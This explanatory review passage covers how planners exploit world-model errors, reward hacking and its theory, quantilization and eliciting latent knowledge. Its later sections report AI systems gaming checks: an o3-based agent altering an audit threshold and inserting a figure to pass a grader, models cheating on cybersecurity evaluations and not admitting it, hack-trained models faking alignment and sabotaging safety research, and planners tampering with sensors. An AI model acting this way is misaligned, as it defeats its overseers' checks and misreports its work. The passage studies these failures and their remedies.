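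In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. The world model was DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained image network extracts. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 iterations, the success rate was 0.28. On 61 problems, Tian and colleagues could directly compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time.

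They also ran 50 candidates from single iterations to see how well the predicted costs still tracked the true costs. At iteration 10, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44 percent did. By then the search had discarded the obviously bad candidates, and most of the remaining differences in predicted cost came from model error.

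The size of the effect on Wall is partly due to a fault in the data. In the released recordings, each unit of action moves the agent two units in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and predicts only half the true change in position. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success after 30 iterations rose to 0.82. The problem had not been apparent earlier because the model's error on held-out data was normal. The released settings for Wall also stop each search after 10 iterations, just before the decline starts.

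This also happens in cases other than Wall. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. For each, they took the problems that the planner had solved at some iteration and counted how many the final plan failed to solve. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 percent of these problems.

Novelty scores, which flag plans whose predicted future looks unlike the training data, barely separated failing plans from successful ones in tests by Tian and colleagues. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56. On the robot-arm task Cube, the best reached 0.63. The search had picked these plans because their predicted endings looked like the goal, so the endings looked ordinary.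 Checking for unusual actions did slightly better on Wall, at 0.63, but worse on Cube, where nearly all the actions were within the normal range.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call the round-trip check. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates what actions would lead from one to the other. If the plan tells the cart to roll ten metres but the predicted states look like a move of five, the plan doesn't match its own prediction. The planner adds this mismatch to the cost:

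cost = predicted cost + λ × (average squared mismatch)

The weight λ adjusts to the spread of costs in each iteration. The three world models in the test predict one state for every five actions. Many different sets of five actions lead to the same place, so the network estimates only the sum of the five. In TwoRoom it could estimate this sum almost perfectly, while a network that estimated each action separately did no better than guessing the average.

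On Wall, the check raised the success rate after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76. It needed no correction to the data and added 0.2 percent to the planning time. The table gives the results for all thirteen combinations, without replanning. MPPI is a planner that averages its candidates, giving more weight to those with low cost. JEPA-WM is another latent world model. In PointMaze, a ball has to reach a goal in a maze.

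| World model | Task | Planner | Solved problems that the final plan fails | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
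| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The six planners that lost at most 8 percent were basically sound. The check did not significantly improve any of them, and five succeeded less often with it. Tian and colleagues recommend first testing a planner on about 50 problems and adding the check only if the planner loses many of the problems it had solved.

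The check suits tasks where actions add up, such as moving across a floor. It helped little on Reacher, where the actions are forces on joints. It is also a learned network with errors of its own, which a long enough search might find. When the search with the check ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success on Wall fell from 0.76 to 0.65, possibly for this reason, but success on Cube rose slightly.

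### When the search is at fault

A plan can also fail because the search missed a better one, in which case the remedy is more or better searching. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, tried to measure how often this happens. The usual CEM draws each of the five actions in a block independently, so they tend to cancel out. They instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times. With the same world models, cost functions and number of candidates, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials. At least 55 percent of the original failures (38 percent at the lower confidence limit) were therefore avoidable without changing the model.

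That figure includes both good plans that the old search missed and overrated plans that it chose, without separating them. The new sampling also lowered success in one setting, on Push-T with a planner that carries out a single sampled plan. There, 35 percent of the planned movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7 percent under CEM.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, also found that searching more can help a great deal. Raising the number of candidates per plan from 320 to 9,000 increased the success rate of a single plan from 12.5 to 67.4 percent on Push-T, and from 16.0 to 64.6 percent on Wall with a DINO-WM model. This doesn't contradict the decline that Tian and colleagues saw, because Zhang and Li compared a small search with a large one without running the plans in between, and they used a differently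 trained copy of DINO-WM.

A comparison of the final candidates is consistent with the iteration-by-iteration test. After the large search, the top-scoring candidate was no better than one picked at random. In PointMaze, for example, it succeeded in 75.7 percent of episodes, compared with 76.9 percent for a random candidate. The score had guided the search to a good region, but it no longer predicted which plans there would work.

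In a very small experiment in *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), more planning at a single decision sometimes led to a worse result. The planner got 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement at one point in a Push-T task and 8 everywhere else. It succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. All the differences came from one of the eight scenes, so the totals are weak evidence of how often this happens. In one of that scene's two cases, going from 4 rounds to 8 cut the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure.

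### Other remedies and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to search less. On Wall, stopping CEM at its best iteration gave 0.56, better than 0.39 but well below the check's 0.76. Limiting actions to the range seen in training gave 0.52 on Wall, and made results slightly worse on Cube and TwoRoom.

Another option is to keep the search close to behaviour the model was trained on. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that samples candidates around the action a trained policy would take, which reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, start from a plan proposed by a network that imitates experts, and score the predicted ending in two ways that must agree. In one example of what they wanted to prevent, CEM found a plan for a Push-T problem with a lower predicted cost than the expert's (4.40 against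 4.75), using actions up to 2.32 times as large as the expert's maximum. Their complete system raised average success on four tasks from 77.5 to 94.8 percent, but it also changed the search method, so not all of the improvement comes from preventing exploitation. A planner that stays near recorded behaviour may miss a better plan that nobody has tried.

**Short horizons.** The safe-horizon formula favours short plans, which give errors less time to build up, but short plans can also make a planner fail much more often. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that used the real simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions were perfect, but that could plan only five steps ahead. It succeeded 92 percent of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41 percent when the target was twenty steps away, about the same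 as the learned model's 40 percent. For the farther target, five steps of prediction weren't enough to distinguish useful moves from useless ones.

For distant goals, replanning while looking only five steps ahead succeeded 30 percent of the time. Looking ahead all the way to the goal succeeded 47 percent of the time, despite the extra prediction error. Using nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration succeeded 76 percent of the time, but someone has to supply those subgoals.

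**Replanning** often makes up for a bad plan. In Zhang and Li's experiments, it raised success in PointMaze from 77.1 to 91.0 percent, though on Push-T it added less than one point after a large search. Tian and colleagues found that on Wall, under the released settings, a second plan brought plain CEM to 0.88, almost level with the 0.89 it reached with the check. So a planner can have a high success rate with replanning even if its individual plans often fail, which matters if a mistake can't be undone.

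**Penalties for uncertainty.** Two methods from 2020 tried to make planners avoid places where the model has too little data. Both were designed for offline learning, where a program has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the adjusted model may underestimate a policy's real-world return but can't overestimate it.

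In the earlier example of two passages, five models predicted an average collision chance of 10 percent for each passage. At 50 points per collision, a shortcut through either is worth 5 points on average. The models' predictions differ by about 0.6 percentage points for the well-recorded passage and 11 for the poorly recorded one. With a weight of 1 on this spread, the penalties are 0.3 and about 5.5 points, so the planner chooses the well-recorded passage. If the other passage had only a 1 percent chance of collision, a shortcut through it would be worth 9.5 points, more than Plan A, but a cautious planner working from fixed data would never discover this.

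The full guarantee requires a large penalty. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the general version of the proof requires λ = 99, so an error of only 0.01 subtracts 0.99 points per step, almost the entire reward. The estimate u is also a heuristic in practice. Yu and colleagues used the variance that a learned model predicts, which can be low even where the model's predictions are wrong.

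In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) instead divide all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. Entering an unknown one ends the imagined run in a state called HALT, with a large negative reward. This also gives an approximate lower bound on the real return, but it can rule out places where the model happens to be right. If the best route goes through unknown combinations, more recordings of other routes won't help. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

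Later work has used both ideas widely. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots. On Wall, however, penalizing disagreement among an ensemble of five models brought success to only 0.61, lower than with the round-trip check, probably because models trained on the same wrong positions make the same mistake.

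Model error may not be the only problem. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, and the uncertainty-penalty methods still failed completely on most environments. The paper's explanation is that these methods train on short imagined runs, and some states appear only at the end of a run. Training uses the estimated values of those states but never corrects them. With a perfect model the uncertainty penalty is zero, so nothing stops those estimates from becoming too high.

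The most direct remedy is to correct the model with more data from the situations where the planner exploits its errors. Sommer and Schilling found that their trained planner, RP1, sometimes missed the cube with its gripper while the world model predicted that the cube had attached to the arm. They ran the planner, added its failures to the model's training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. On a harder version of the Cube task, success rose from 83.4 to 88.6 percent with one world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 percent with another. They could not say when the problem would come back. The method also needs the failures to happen first, which is harmless in a simulator but could mean real collisions in the warehouse.

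## Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Plan C, in which the cart blocks its camera, scores highest even though the world model predicts the plan's result correctly. More data would only make the prediction more certain. Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't help either, because blocking the camera takes five steps and the quickest real delivery takes ten.

A reward is misspecified if it ranks some behaviours differently from how the designer would rank them with full knowledge of their results. Researchers call the computed reward a proxy reward because it stands in for a true reward that designers can rarely write down. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while failing to do what the designer wanted. A misspecified reward may do little damage until search or training finds behaviour that the reward overrates.

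A policy can also fail when the reward is right, because it learned the wrong aim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known example, in which a game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation. Running the plan for real and looking at the reward helps to tell the three failures apart:

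| Failure | What is wrong | Warehouse example | Reward when the plan runs for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model exploitation | The prediction | The model predicts that the cart fits through a gap that is too narrow | Lower than predicted |
| Reward hacking | The reward | The cart blocks the camera that checks for deliveries | As high as predicted |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The learned aim | The packing desk stood by the window throughout training, so the cart still drives to the window after someone moves the desk | High in training, low after the change |

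### Which proxies are safe to maximize

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a designer can write a simpler reward that leaves out some of what matters but never favours the wrong plan. It calls two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. The definition of model exploitation in the previous section copies this one, with two world models in place of two rewards.

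One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking of two choices, although it treats some unequal choices as ties. A proxy that rewards only the attic reverses a ranking, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values twice as much.

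Even the safe proxy is safe only if the robot is limited to its eight fixed choices. Suppose the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on a random half of days, earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy and is worth an average of 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns nothing from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

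Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens if the set of policies contains an open subset, the same condition as in the theorem on world models. On such a set, if two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, they must rank all the policies the same way, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. Writing a proxy that is completely safe to maximize is therefore as hard as specifying how the true reward ranks every policy.

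The proof is shorter than the one for world models because the return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. For a given reward, the direction in these visit counts that increases the return fastest is the same at every policy. If two rewards have different directions, a small step produces a reversal, as it does for world models. If their directions match at one policy, they match at every policy, which took extra work to prove for world models.

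For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that every reward has at least one safe proxy that isn't equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this result in 2026 by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, because any two points lie on a line. If the only plans are the long aisle and the shortcut, any other reward ranks them in the same order, ranks them in the opposite order, or ties them and is useless. Adding camera-blocking as a third plan makes a safe, non-equivalent proxy possible. A reward of 20 for each delivery that a person confirms, and nothing else, ties the long aisle with the shortcut and ranks both above blocking the camera. This reward can't identify the safer route, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

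The theorem doesn't show that hacking will happen. It counts a reversal even when the behaviour has a low proxy score and a high true value, and training is unlikely to find such behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They still conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable. They advise developers to train with these rewards in a controlled setting and check the resulting policy before deploying it.

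*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Take a better policy π and a worse policy π′ that the world model ranks in the wrong order. Now keep the real environment and define a new reward,

R′(s, a) = F′(s, a) − F(s, a),

where F′ and F are the real visit counts of π′ and π. This pays for whatever the worse policy does more often. The worse policy's lead under R′ is the sum of the squared differences in visit counts, which is always positive, so a wrong reward reproduces the reversal with no error in prediction.

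The reverse construction can fail. Suppose a machine's true reward is 1 for each press of the left button, whatever happens afterwards, and the proxy rewards presses of the right button instead. The proxy is hackable, but errors in predicting what follows a press cannot change the return under either reward. A planner with perfect predictions could therefore still hack the proxy, even though it would have no model errors to exploit.

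### Proxies that work until something optimizes them

Designers choose proxies that seem to work in the cases they have in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a less strict definition of reward hacking on this observation. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the simulator, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

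A very high correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not by itself make the proxy safe to maximize. Suppose the warehouse evaluator now subtracts 50 for each collision but still relies on the camera. It gives the long aisle 8, the shortcut 5 and blocking the camera 15. The true values are 8, 5 and −5, since blocking the camera uses five steps and delivers nothing. The human drivers described earlier take the long aisle on 60 percent of trips, block the camera on one in a million, and take the shortcut on the rest. Over these trips, the correlation between the two rewards is above 0.9999. But a cart that maximizes the proxy always blocks the camera and earns a true reward of −5, while the drivers average 6.8.

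Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. If μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the two policies spend on each combination of state and action, then

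χ² = Σ μ² / μ₀ − 1

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. In standard units, the remainder has size √(1 − r²), and changing the visits can raise the proxy by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² through it. Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward. This limit holds only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy has no chance of doing.

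Training can then maximize the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). In the warehouse, λ is about 0.02. Always blocking the camera gains 8.2 points on the proxy, but χ² is about a million, so the penalty is about 20. Always taking the long aisle gains 1.2 points, with a penalty of less than 0.02. The best policy under this penalty takes the long aisle on nearly every trip but still blocks the camera on about 0.03 percent of trips.

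Developers of chatbots already use a related penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward learned from people's preferences. That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small changes in action can add up over a long run. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The KL divergence also grows slowly. When a behaviour becomes a million times as likely, the KL penalty for it is proportional to the logarithm of a million, about 14, while the χ² penalty is proportional to a million.

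They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political damage from some decisions. In the diabetes simulation, it prioritizes the cost of insulin. The RLHF test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the gridworld, a robot has to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

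| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
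| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy did worse than the base policy in all five environments. The penalty on visits beat the base policy every time, though in the pandemic simulation it recovered only a small part of the improvement possible with the true reward. In RLHF the model gives a single reply, so penalizing actions and penalizing visits are equivalent, and only the choice between KL and χ² matters. These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because they use the best λ for each, and finding it requires the true reward, which a designer lacks. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the penalty on visits worked over a wider range of λ values.

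Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider that method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train the policy against the least favourable reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and report better worst-case returns across five environments. The designer still has to guess r. The correlation also doesn't constrain the reward where the base policy never goes, so the worst case there is unlimited.

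### Reward hacking in language models

People often use "reward hacking" more loosely for language models. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a model settling, during training, on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the steps look ordinary. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 had to audit a list of transactions and get its report past a checking script. The audit script reported no anomalies, and the checker rejected the report as not thorough enough. The agent then lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000. It found that the audit script had flagged five transactions but, because of a bug, printed a total of zero. So it typed a 5 into the report, and the checker gave it full marks. The agent later fixed the bug but left the threshold at 1,000, although only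 two of the five transactions would have counted at the original threshold.

The case came from a contest with 295 entries. Contributors could adjust a task until an agent misbehaved, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured rates of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking any shortcut that the task's rules or scope exclude, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read each record of the models' reasoning and actions. It can miss cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

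All five models cheated. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and infers that training methods matter more. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss it. Because these were tests with no reward at stake, they show that the models cheat but not which part of training caused it. AISI did not test a remedy.

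**Wider misalignment.** In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on what else a model learns when training rewards it for hacking. Jose and Stastny (2026), who replicated the effect, summarize the findings in *Shallow Beliefs*. Models trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests went on to pretend to share their trainers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that describes hacking as acceptable in this setting. Models trained this way still hacked but did not develop the wider misalignment.

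For their own experiment, Jose and Stastny altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct program would fail. The instructions to the model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, hinted that it could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. The five runs without a remedy scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompts, scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

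They also tried to teach the model the same message beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after the same reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without a remedy. Whether inoculation prompting itself works is also unsettled. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from it in the models tested.

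**Reward-seeking.** A model that hacks may be following a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, or it may have a general tendency to work out what the grader (the program that scores its outputs) rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the general tendency reward-seeking, and point out that a reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. In one of their examples, a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones.

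To measure the tendency, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but then needs the tool to finish its task. When the copies were made from a late checkpoint (a saved version of the model) in o3's reinforcement learning, the first broke its promise 87 percent of the time and the second 9 percent. With an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The invented beliefs about the grader made much more difference late in training.

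In a separate test of programming style, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack raised the grader's influence on it from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second model trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. If the pattern holds more widely, good scores on alignment tests become weaker evidence of alignment, because a reward-seeker that recognizes a test has a reason to pass it.

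### Should a planner look for the highest-rated plan?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should not build systems that search for whichever plan an evaluator rates highest. The argument needs four premises:

1. Among enough possible plans, an evaluator badly overrates some.
2. A strong search for the highest rating finds those plans.
3. Designers can't make the evaluator reliable enough to prevent this.
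4. A system can be useful without aiming at the evaluator's rating.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports the claim that errors exist, but not that they are large. Some evaluators have no relevant errors. A chess program can search for a win without limit, because the rules define a win exactly and a win is what its designers want. Most tasks outside games have no rule that exactly defines what the designers want.

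Whether a search finds the errors depends on how thorough it is. Tian and colleagues found that longer searches replaced working plans with failing ones in the Wall task, but not in PointMaze. Those errors were in the world model, but a planner chooses plans by their final score alone, so a fault in the reward can mislead it in the same way. The premise that a search will find the errors is sound for a strong search but weak when the planner compares only a few ordinary plans.

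The claim that designers can't repair the evaluator is harder to defend. The warehouse can replace the camera check with a barcode scan at the packing desk. An evaluator also only needs to be right about the plans the generator is likely to propose, and the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues is one way to keep the generator within that set of plans. But AISI's models often tried several ways of cheating in one evaluation, so a model may just try another loophole after designers close the first.

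The alternative would be a system that aims to deliver the parcel and so rejects the camera plan whatever its rating. In a 2022 work cited by Højmark and colleagues, Turner also argued that a model can act in ways that reliably earn reward without representing reward. The coin-collecting agent is an example, but it acquired the wrong aim. In the o3 experiment, further training made behaviour depend more on the grader. One can also object that any planner has to compare plans somehow, and that its own estimates will contain errors that the search can find. A defender of Turner's view can answer that a system that aims to deliver the parcel, unlike one that aims for a high rating, has a reason to avoid plans that would fool its own judgement. That seems right, but nobody yet has a dependable way to train a system to have such an aim and confirm that it does.

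The objection is therefore strong against searching intensively over many plans with an evaluator that nobody can fully check. It doesn't rule out every use of ratings, because a designer can keep the evaluator and limit how much its highest ratings count.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed a simple version of this in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P of ordinary plans, such as those human drivers choose. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from the remaining plans in proportion to P. It imitates the drivers when q = 1 and becomes a search for the highest-scoring plan as q approaches zero.

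Its guarantee needs no knowledge of where the evaluator is wrong. Cutting the distribution down to a fraction q and rescaling it makes any one plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If Q is the new distribution and c(p) is the harm done by plan p, which can't be negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(p) c(p) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(p) c(p)

The sum on the right is the ordinary expected harm. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer can do at most ten times as much harm on average as the drivers it imitates.

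Suppose the warehouse goes back to its original reward, which has no penalty for collisions. The long aisle scores 8, the shortcut 10 and blocking the camera 15. The drivers' habits are the same as before, and the shortcut leads to a collision 10 percent of the time. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring half of the drivers' trips. That half includes every camera-blocking trip, every shortcut (40 percent of all trips) and enough long-aisle trips (10 percent of all trips) to fill the rest. Of the trips it keeps, 80 percent take the shortcut and 20 percent take the long aisle.

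| q | Long aisle | Shortcut | Camera blocked | Chance of a collision | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1 trip in 1,000,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 1 trip in 500,000 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.1 | Never | Nearly always | 1 trip in 100,000 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.000001 | Never | Never | Every trip | None | None |

The guarantee works well against the camera trick, because drivers almost never use it, but badly against the shortcut, which they use routinely. A quantilizer can multiply any harm that is common in the base distribution, so the warehouse still needs a penalty for collisions or a limit on them. With the 50-point penalty restored, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 takes the long aisle on all but one trip in 100,000.

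Picking the best of N plans drawn from P has a similar limit. A plan can be picked only if it is drawn, so its probability is at most N times what it was under P. A planner that compares ten such plans is therefore about as restrained as a quantilizer at q = 0.1, while one that compares 9,000 has little restraint.

The guarantee also weakens if the system quantilizes each step separately. Five decisions at q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely, so the method has to apply to whole plans. It also limits good plans as much as bad ones. If drivers take a faster, equally safe route once in 10,000 trips, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000.

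## Judging plans by outcomes or by foresight

Quantilization keeps the evaluator's score but limits how far a planner can exploit it. A designer can also change what the score is based on. For Plan C, in which the cart blocks its camera, the designer could give the evaluator better evidence of where the parcel ended up, or have it ignore the recorded result and judge, before each step, whether the step looks useful. In January 2025 two research groups reached opposite conclusions about which to prefer, partly because they were studying different failures.

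Plan C is an example of sensor tampering, which means changing what a sensor shows instead of the thing it is meant to measure.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse sensor tampering through an imaginary security system that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned model takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch and rate the predicted videos. A second model learns to imitate these ratings, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest.

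A video of the diamond on its pedestal gets a high rating. The planner can produce one by stopping a thief or by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Suppose stopping the thief works 90 percent of the time, the picture works 99 percent of the time, and a visible diamond scores 1. The picture then has the higher expected score, 0.99 against 0.90, even if the thief always gets away with the diamond. Both figures are correct predictions of what the camera will show.

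More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors fast enough to stay ahead of their own planner.

Their alternative starts from information the predictor must have computed. If its calculations had left out the picture, it would have predicted an empty pedestal after the theft. The information that would change people's ratings is therefore somewhere in the network's internal calculations, although it doesn't appear in the video. Extracting it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

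The natural approach is to train a reporter, an additional network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays accurate in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer.

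In simple situations people's beliefs are true, so both reporters answer correctly. When the planner finds a trick that no viewer would notice, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If people mislabel some of the training examples, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

### Two fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a case, even an unlikely one, in which it would fail. They want a method that still works when the planner is far more capable than the people overseeing it.

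One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. Viewers who think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will wrongly believe that the diamond is safe, so training penalizes a reporter that imitates them. The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all 100. It does as well in training as a direct translator, but it fails if the planner exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

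Another proposal relies on the predictor computing the video last. A human simulator needs the video, while a direct translator needs only the diamond's location, which is computed earlier. Training could therefore penalize a reporter for relying on late parts of the calculation. The counterexample is a careful thief who first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is fixed, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the thief may still steal it. Suppose a reporter answers yes as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. It will sometimes finish earlier than an honest reporter, so the penalty can favour it even though it reports a stolen diamond as safe.

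Both counterexamples are thought experiments. They show that the fixes could fail, not how often they would fail in a real network.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report by Christiano and colleagues, later examined installing extra sensors that the predictor never has to predict and showing their readings only to the people who label the examples. A capable network might work out from other clues where those sensors are. A human simulator could then predict their readings too, and report what people would believe after seeing all the readings.

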